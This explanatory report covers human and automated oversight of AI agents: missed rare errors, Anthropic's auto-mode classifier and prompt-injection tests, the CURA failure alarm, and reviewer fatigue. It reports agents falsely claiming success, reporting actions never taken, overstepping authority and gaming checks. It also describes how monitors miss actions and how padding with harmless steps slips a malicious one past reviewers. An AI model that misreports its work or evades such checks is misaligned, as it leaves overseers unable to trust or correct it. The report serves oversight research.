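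The screen showed the agent's plan as text beside the live page, which also split people's attention. Eight people described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. A supervisor of four agents would have four plans and four pages to follow, which would presumably make both problems worse.

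When Operator explicitly asked for confirmation, people almost always examined the action and then approved it. People may check an action when prompted and still not notice what is wrong with it.

### Looking without seeing

Rare errors are hard to see even for someone who is looking. The evidence comes mainly from visual search experiments, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and report whether it is there. As targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In some experiments, it raised the share missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

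Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 40–60% of the trials contained a target with searches in which 1–30% did. The analysis separates two possible causes. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell a target from everything else. The criterion, c, is how much evidence they want before they report a target. In the standard model,

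share of targets missed = 1 − Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of false alarms = Φ(−d′/2 − c),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With a d′ of 2.5 and a c of 0, a person misses 11% of targets and raises a false alarm in 11% of trials without one. If c rises to 0.75, they miss 31% and raise false alarms in only 2%. They can tell targets apart just as well as before, but they need more convincing.

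Caruso and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards "nothing there" by 1.80 on Hedges' g (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity showed no reliable change (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

Eye tracking suggests that rare targets cause two of the four failures. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer, so they may never look at the target. People also often fail to identify a rare target that they do look at, according to CREST's *Detecting rare targets*, a guide based on security research.

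People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches from a phone game in which players screen airport baggage. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). These results come from a game, though, and some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise for reasons other than rarity.

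How often a supervisor encounters errors depends on what they check. The best agents on EverydayBench failed nearly half of its errands, so someone who checks finished errands will encounter errors often. If someone instead confirms every action in a 30-step booking with one wrong date, only about 3% of their checks involve an error. Their task is then much like a baggage screener's, even before approval fatigue sets in. The same is true of supervisors who check whole runs of clearly specified office tasks, because the best agents rarely fail at those.

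Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Supervisors may never hear about the errors they missed, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect for them. But a supervisor who never discovers these errors will think the agent makes fewer than it does.

One remedy is to plant known errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found that people missed fewer rare targets when they were given occasional test images followed by feedback. The benefit depended on how often the tests contained the same type of target, so planted date errors might not help a supervisor spot a wrong income figure. But in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system if someone artificially raised its failure rate.

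Bainbridge also doubted that operators could watch for rare faults by effort alone. Earlier experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively monitor a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down a number without noticing what it is. A supervisor who clicks "yes" beside "Date: 15 June" may likewise not have noticed the date.

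### Seeing without recognising a problem

In the dark-pattern experiment, people saw the registration form but often wrongly accepted it as normal because they were used to seeing one on other websites.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more detail with a single coding agent. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained an error that the automatic checks did not detect. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

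People fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results. They missed the other 43, and in 79% of those cases they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the Magentic-UI redesign study, people who accepted wrong answers were also fairly confident.

Participants readily caught the visible failures, but the design made this easy because a comment pointed to the problem and nobody could submit the code until the checks passed. The experiment shows that people catch errors when the signal is clear, but it does not separate the effect of seeing a failed check from the effects of the comment and the submission rule.

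Few people had simply skipped checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond the compulsory check:

| How far people got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory check | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the error | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |
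| Fixed the error after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed the error another way, such as by reading the code | 2 |

One task was to calculate a member's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The faulty code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a careful test with a cancelled charge. A test with one approved charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero and the code would give a different number.

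A check is useful only if its result would be different when the error is present. Suppose the chance of an error is e, and a check exposes an error with probability s and never rejects correct work. If the work passes, the chance that it is still wrong is

e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)].

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the benefits agent has entered a wrong income figure. The site displays its confirmation page either way, so looking at it catches no errors (s = 0), and the supervisor should still put the chance at 20%. If comparing the figure with the payslip catches nine errors in ten, a figure that passes has about a 2% chance of being wrong. Both checks take effort and feel like checking. Asking the agent whether it is sure may be no better than looking at the confirmation page, because an agent that has misread the payslip could easily misread it again.

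In 34 of the 43 misses, the faulty code was on screen, but people never produced evidence that could have exposed the error. The logs don't show whether they read the faulty line and found it plausible or never looked at it. The clearest examples of people seeing an error without recognising it are the five cases in which they produced the evidence but misread it.

People who described themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent errors, compared with 39% for intermediate users and 57% for advanced users. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Similarly, knowing the income rules for a benefits form may matter more than knowing the agent. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference may be time spent on the repair. When they caught the error, they also spent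 a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Someone who has to keep answering other agents will have fewer such pauses.

People also fixed more of the silent errors after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, rising from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. They did extra checks just as often, but were better at recognising what those checks revealed. Among people whose checks produced evidence of an error, 11 out of 15 recognised the error in the first three tasks and 19 out of 20 in the last three. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement.

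People seemed to pay closer attention only briefly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after the agent had got one task right in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds for web agents, a supervisor who catches a mistake by the dinner agent might check its next result carefully, then relax if that result is correct.

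### Recognising a problem too late

Some people realize they have missed something almost as soon as they answer. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses come from this haste. They could catch these mistakes when they were allowed to correct their last answer. Later researchers have generally found it hard to reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, so allowing corrections probably doesn't work for every kind of search.

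A website could offer a similar chance by holding a payment for a few seconds after the user approves it. Someone supervising one agent may still be looking at the page when they realise the date is wrong, but someone supervising four may already have moved on to the next request.

Other problems stay hidden until they are serious. Bainbridge described automatic controls that compensate for a fault as it develops, so nobody sees the trend until it is out of control. She concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A web agent that works around every obstacle can hide trouble in the same way. If the airline's site rejects a passenger's name and the flight agent tries other spellings until one is accepted, the supervisor may learn of the problem only at the airport. Sidekick's status colour would also hide such a warning, because it stays green through the first few errors.

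Noticing an error late is worse when the person then has to take over. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the rest, which is often the hardest part. Operators lose skills they no longer use, so they are out of practice when something unusual happens. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. If a flight-booking agent gets stuck on an unfamiliar form just before a fare expires, its user has a few minutes at most to do the same.

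Bainbridge based these points on observation and earlier studies, and did not test them in an experiment. Unlike machinery, a web page usually waits for the next click, so her argument applies best when there is a deadline, such as an expiring fare or a restaurant about to close.

People may also realise only afterwards that they had stopped checking. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, several of whom had noticed a lapse only when a result surprised them. One said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

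### Which failures users expect to miss

Experiments cover only the errors that researchers choose to plant. For a wider view, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find accounts of agents handling a task in ways the user did not expect. They found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups:

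| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Keeps running without making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Departs from an approved plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports an action it never took |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Takes a serious step without asking |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should |
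| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals a customer's details |
| Gaming the goal | 1.9% | Passes the check but misses the point |

The shares reflect what people post about, mostly in coding communities. They don't measure how often each failure happens, and they leave out errors that nobody notices.

Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of these failures for seriousness and ease of noticing. Each person rated five categories, so each category received only 14 to 17 ratings. Failures rated as more serious tended to be rated as less easy to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Serious failures that people expected to miss included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without permission and falsely reporting an action as done. In the evening example, the dinner agent might pay without asking, or the benefits agent might report submitting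 a form that it never sent.

These are users' opinions about what they would notice, and nobody tested whether they would have caught the failures. The two ratings may also be linked because people consider a failure more serious if it could go undetected. Even so, the result fits the silent-error experiment. Failures are easier to catch when they leave a sign on the screen, and many of the failures that worry users most don't.

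People's own experience is a poor guide to what they miss. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than did those who had not, and as easier to notice than did those who only thought it plausible. But people can report experiencing a failure only if they noticed it. Memory is also unreliable. When asked for an example at the start, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure. None mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 who later rated it said they had experienced it.

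### Whether better agents help

Better agents make fewer errors, but people may miss a larger share of those that remain. The expected number of errors that get through is

tasks × error rate × share missed.

A more accurate agent can let fewer errors through even if its supervisor misses a larger share of them. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 tasks wrong and its supervisor misses 40% of the errors, so eight get through. If a better agent gets only five wrong and the supervisor misses 70% of them, 3.5 get through on average. These numbers are invented, but a supervisor can never miss more than 100% of the errors. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people missed 61% of the silent errors. If an agent made half as many silent errors, fewer would get through even if people caught none of them.

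However, fewer errors do not always mean less harm. Improvements may remove mostly the easy errors, such as failed clicks, and leave misread payslips and wrong assumptions, which are harder to catch and can do more damage. There are hints of this in Artificial Analysis' office tests, where the remaining errors were mostly misreadings.

People may also give better agents harder work. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of Reddit complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about wasted time and resources grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that users may have handed over larger tasks as agents improved, though changes in who posts could also have affected the figures.

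Bainbridge wrote that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators so rarely have to step in. Few people, however, will train in a simulator before using an agent for an everyday task such as ordering dinner. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of published cases, concludes that technology has become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remain. Published cases don't show how common such problems are.

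The benefit of better agents also depends on how many tasks people give them. If the supervisor in the example assigns four times as many tasks in response, the agents make 20 errors again. At a miss rate of 70%, the supervisor misses 14 of them instead of eight. The agents complete more tasks correctly, but the supervisor now has 400 results to check and a quarter as much time for each.

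## Automated checks and alarms that share the work

The more tasks people give to agents, the less time they have to check each one, so it makes sense to have software do some of the checking. The best data on how people check agents themselves come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported a 93% approval rate for single actions in March.

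Anthropic suspects that many users click through the prompts without reading them. This is approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize prompts less after answering many of them. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different result.

By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Without an automated check, these users' agents would often run commands that nothing had checked.

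### One planted command

To compare people with software, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run that command. Anthropic then ran the same commands through its classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action.

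The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier 89%. The published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, the two would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of the ones it caught.

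Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and one planted command per person can't show much about how people behave over weeks. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it did not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in these sessions, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, these problems don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

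Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted that constant approval doesn't work. But he pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

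### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic calls this system auto mode. An agent can read files and edit those inside the current project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the edits are easy to review and reverse. The classifier checks most other actions, such as running a command or starting another agent, before they happen.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

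| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through more harmful actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. In one example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The same problem could arise if a user asked a browser agent to "sort out" a benefits form, which may or may not mean submitting it.

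The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that Claude cannot argue for a bad action, and removes web pages and files so that instructions hidden in them cannot influence its decision. A separate program scans the pages and files for prompt injections and warns Claude when it finds something suspicious.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand. A false alarm therefore often requires only one more attempt by the agent, without involving the user.

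Manager agents need extra checks because a subagent receives its instructions from the manager, not from the user. If the manager tells a subagent to delete a folder, the instruction looks like a user's request. The classifier therefore checks each task when the manager hands it over, and can refuse it. When the work comes back, the classifier also reviews the subagent's actions in case a web page has hijacked it, but can then only add a warning to the result.

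### Auto mode outside coding

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The browser version already had a similar check. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, the check compares consequential actions, such as submitting a form or sending a message, with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. Claude still asks before certain costly or irreversible actions, such as making a purchase or sharing personal data. If the check keeps blocking actions, Claude goes back to asking at every step in that browser session.

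In the evening example, the automatic check would therefore mainly save the user from approving the steps before making the payments and submitting the benefits form.

The coding results may not carry over to the browser, because the text of a command usually shows what it does, while a click at screen coordinates means little without the page. Like Sidekick's check, the coding check would probably miss a misread income figure, because entering income is part of filling in the benefits form.

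The evidence on attacks through web pages is more direct. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. The agents used a browser connection that the firm had built without the safeguards in Anthropic's Chrome extension. None of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. With all permission checks off, Anthropic's latest models still resisted nearly all the attacks, with an average success rate of 0.09%. The check made a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where an automatic reviewer cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Newer versions of both products may perform differently.

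Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier's coding version and helped Anthropic improve it. The share of Apollo's attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier should miss a smaller share in ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

None of these tests involved one person supervising several agents, although some people already use auto mode that way. An engineer at one of Anthropic's customers usually runs three or four coding sessions in parallel and checks in when necessary. He goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams.

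### CURA, an alarm for runs that are going wrong

Auto mode looks for dangerous actions, but an agent can also fail through a series of harmless ones, such as clicking the wrong menu until it gives up. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm for this kind of failure. The alarm runs outside the agent and can only read what the agent does.

They tested it on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The agent, built on the model Qwen3.7-Plus, fully completed 290 and failed 71. In 64 of the 71 failures, it ended by claiming success. In six others it ran out of steps, and in the last a content filter stopped it, so the agent never reported a failure itself.

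A supervisor would have learned almost nothing from these claims. When the agent said it had finished successfully, it was right 80.7% of the time, barely above its overall success rate of 80.3%. The agent's reasoning during the run was often more informative. In one failed browser task it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles", and later reported that the task was done.

CURA picks up such phrases as one of six signals. The others are the amount of text the agent produces, how far its pace and screen changes depart from those in successful runs, how much the next screen differs from a prediction, how the agent moves between screens, and whether it keeps returning to familiar ones. At each step, CURA combines the signals into a score S, which is higher when the run looks less like a successful one. It then updates a running total W:

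W(new) = max(0, W(old) + S − 0.5).

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold, which was about 17 in the main setting. If S is 2 at every step, W grows by 1.5 each time and the alarm goes off at the twelfth step. A step with an S of 0 lowers W by only 0.5, so CURA can detect trouble that comes and goes, whereas Sidekick's error counter resets to zero after one successful action.

The user chooses what share of successful runs may set off a false alarm, say 10%, and a statistical test on past successes finds a threshold that keeps to this limit with 95% confidence. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so CURA can meet it and still miss most failures. It also holds only while new successful runs resemble the past ones. When the researchers gave the agent a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled, and they would have had to set the threshold again.

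| Limit on false alarms | Successful runs with an alarm | Failures detected | Median steps of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

CURA also kept false alarms within these limits on average when tested on successful runs that had not been used to set it up, and it detected slightly fewer failures (24%, 41% and 56%). At the middle setting, a much simpler alarm that went off after a certain number of steps detected 34% of the 71 failures, about five fewer than CURA.

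With the 10% limit, the whole test would have produced about 49 alarms, 30 of them for real failures. That list would help a supervisor decide which agent to look at. But another 41 failures would have produced no alarm, about one in eight of the runs without one. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the agent fails. If it failed only 4% of its tasks and CURA's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one alarm in five would be real.

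CURA detected 61% of failures in tasks that used several programs but only 22% in browser tasks, and none in tasks that used only a media player or a document editor. The failed runs it missed tended to end quickly, without repetition or other signs of difficulty. An agent that misread a payslip while filling in a benefits form, or worked from a wrong assumption, would probably fail this way. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan perfectly, but the plan called for the wrong formatting.

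An alarm can go to another model instead of a person. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks and had Claude Opus 5 step in when the alarm went off, using the 20% limit. It stepped in on 38 of them, and 23 of the 70 runs succeeded. The researchers estimate that about 13 of these might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The alarm had also gone off in 46 runs that originally succeeded, and eight of those failed when rerun with the same help. The net gain was 15 tasks, which raised the success rate from 80.3% to 84.5%. Stopping every run at an alarm would have lowered the success rate, because some of those runs were going to succeed.

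All of these runs involved one agent at a time and no human supervisor. CURA's false-alarm limit applies to each run, so someone supervising several agents will get more false alarms in total. At a rate of 6.6%, four successful runs have a 24% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.934⁴), if the alarms are independent.

### Why most alarms can be false

Other systems judge each action before the agent takes it. *When Actions Go Off-Task* studies how to detect and correct actions that depart from the user's intent because of an attack or the agent's faulty reasoning. *CORA* offers a statistical guarantee for agents that operate phone apps. When harmful actions are rare, even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms.

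Suppose five agents each take six actions a minute, which makes 1,800 actions an hour. If 0.1% of them are harmful, there are 1.8 harmful actions an hour. A check that detects 90% of these raises 1.6 true alarms. If it also flags 1% of harmless actions, it raises about 18 false ones. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

h × d / [h × d + (1 − h) × f],

where h is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. In this example the share is about 8%. The table compares it with the results for auto mode, using its detection rates for overeager actions.

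| | Detection | False-alarm rate | True alarms an hour | False alarms an hour | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 90% | 1% | 1.6 | 18 | 8% |
| Auto mode, first stage | 93.4% | 8.5% | 1.7 | 153 | 1% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 1.5 | 7 | 17% |

The number of agents and the share of harmful actions are invented, and the auto mode rates come from coding, so this is only an illustration. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, the check in the first row would raise about 110 false alarms for each true alarm.

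In the first row, an alarm arrives about every three minutes. If the supervisor needs 80 seconds for each, as in the earlier example of checking several agents, alarms take up 26 minutes of every hour. More than nine in ten are false, which is likely to cause the same fatigue as approval prompts. The supervisor may also miss the real errors, because people tend to miss rare targets.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few harmful actions. Detecting every harmful action would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8% to 9%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 15%. The supervisor also needs to know why an alarm went off, because they can dismiss an alarm much more safely when it gives a specific reason, such as "payment to a restaurant you did not name", than when it reads only "unusual activity".

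Auto mode avoids much of the problem by sending blocked actions back to the agent instead of the user. If it blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, an agent taking six actions a minute would have about twenty false blocks in 5,000 actions, or nearly 14 hours. Three false blocks in a row could return control to the user sooner if the agent keeps trying similar actions. But the user may not hear about correct blocks either, and so may not learn that an agent has repeatedly tried something dangerous.

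### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

If alarms wear people out, sending people more cases could make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* demonstrates this in a simulation from June 2026. The simulation uses 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or installing software, and most are deliberately hard to judge. A language model gives each action a risk score. Actions below a chosen score run automatically, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer.

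The reviewer makes no mistakes until they reach their capacity, C. After that, the chance that they catch a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%:

chance of catching it = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)), for review number n above C.

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Sending too few actions to this reviewer lets dangerous ones run unchecked, but sending too many uses up their attention on harmless ones. The best point is somewhere in between:

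| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that get through | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation had no human reviewers, and its result follows from the assumption that its simulated reviewers get worse with every review and never recover. About two thirds of its actions were dangerous, a much larger share than in ordinary work. Three AI reviewers with different attitudes to risk also agreed only moderately on which of 125 actions were risky.

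Anthropic's tester study provides some evidence of a decline, though from a much lower start than the simulated reviewer's. The testers' catch rate for dangerous commands fell from 17% to 5%, while the simulated reviewer's fell from 100% to 20%. If people behave like the testers, keeping a reviewer fresh would gain about 12 percentage points at most, and even a fresh reviewer would miss five in six dangerous commands. Reviewers would then need cases they can judge well, as well as fewer cases.

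The simulation also suggests that an attacker could get a malicious action through by putting many harmless ones before it. After 50 harmless actions, a malicious one got through 40% of the time if the system sent most routine actions to the reviewer, but never if it sent only about a quarter of them. A longer series of harmless actions eventually worked at the lower rate too.

### Limits on reviewing and planted errors

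*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. It suggests tracking how long requests wait, how many the reviewer approves each hour, how long they spend on each and how often they disagree. When the workload exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in another reviewer. Low-risk, reversible actions can go to an automatic check instead.

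The figures used earlier give a rough limit of 31 checks an hour for a supervisor who spends 80 seconds on each check and should be busy no more than 70% of the time. The alarms in the five-agent example would use up nearly two thirds of that before the supervisor had checked any finished work. The tester study suggests that the number of prompts in a session matters too, so a limit might also require a break after, say, 50 prompts. For the four evening errands, the software could hold back the price comparison until the user has dealt with the dinner payment.

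Planted errors can show whether a reviewer is still paying attention. Reid and colleagues propose adding artificial failures to the approval requests and measuring how many the reviewer catches. They also suggest having experts judge old cases with plenty of time, then replaying those cases to the reviewer under a normal workload. The difference between their results shows how much the workload causes people to miss.

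Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest that missing a planted error, or "canary", could trigger a break, a change of task or more training. They also propose scheduled breaks and splitting long supervision into shifts among several people. Another warning sign could be review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. They caution that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge performance.

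Measuring a reviewer this way takes a lot of planted errors. If someone catches eight out of ten, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 97%. Even with 40 out of 50, the interval runs from about 66% to 90%. A company with many reviewers could collect that much data. Someone whose agents run a few errands a week could not, so an occasional planted error would serve them mainly as practice.

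Test errors also have to be harmless if the reviewer misses them. Anthropic's study did this by changing only the text of the prompt. On a booking site, the software could show a confirmation with the wrong date, then reveal the test before the agent pays. Tests should be infrequent, because reviewers who expect them may dismiss real errors as tests.

Neither report tested its recommendations on people supervising agents. The support for planted errors comes mainly from the visual search experiments with test images.

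### Whether automation pushes people out

Automatic checks leave people with fewer decisions, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that current AI agents already weaken the abilities people need to supervise them. Their argument applies Bainbridge's point about out-of-practice operators to people who supervise agents. They add that developers may use people's approvals to train the next model. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward agents for sounding confident.

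In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh warn that users become "liability sponges" or "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little chance to prevent. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is not enough, because users also need to understand what the system can do, see enough of its work and have real control over it.

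In fieldwork at a biology laboratory, an automated check on an agent's result approved work that an expert would have rejected. Researchers asked the agent to compare the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, and by chance its answer was close enough to pass the check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

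Passi co-wrote both publications, so they are not independent. The August paper argues a position and draws much of its evidence from other kinds of automation and AI tools. Neither publication measured whether people supervise worse after a classifier takes over their approvals.

Reflexive approval is weak oversight. In Anthropic's study, removing the testers and keeping the classifier would have lost six of the 1,053 catches. A person who approves nearly everything gets little practice in judging actions, and their clicks may mainly make them responsible for the result. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for anything that needs no human judgement, and approval prompts only for decisions that require it.

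The reply is convincing about detection, but approvals may have other effects that the study did not measure. Clicking through the steps can give people a rough idea of what an agent is doing. Some developers lost track of what their agents were doing when ParallelPilot's dashboard replaced their manual checks, although they managed more agents. If the flight payment is the only prompt all evening, the user may be fresh but know little about how the agent chose the flight.

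Automatic checks also don't settle who is responsible. Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. If the classifier lets through a wrong payment, the user has to get the money back, even though they were never asked about it. Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them to share this responsibility, with independent reviews of failures and access to the relevant records. Someone booking a flight at home has no such organisation to share it with, so more of the responsibility would have to fall on the company that built the agent.
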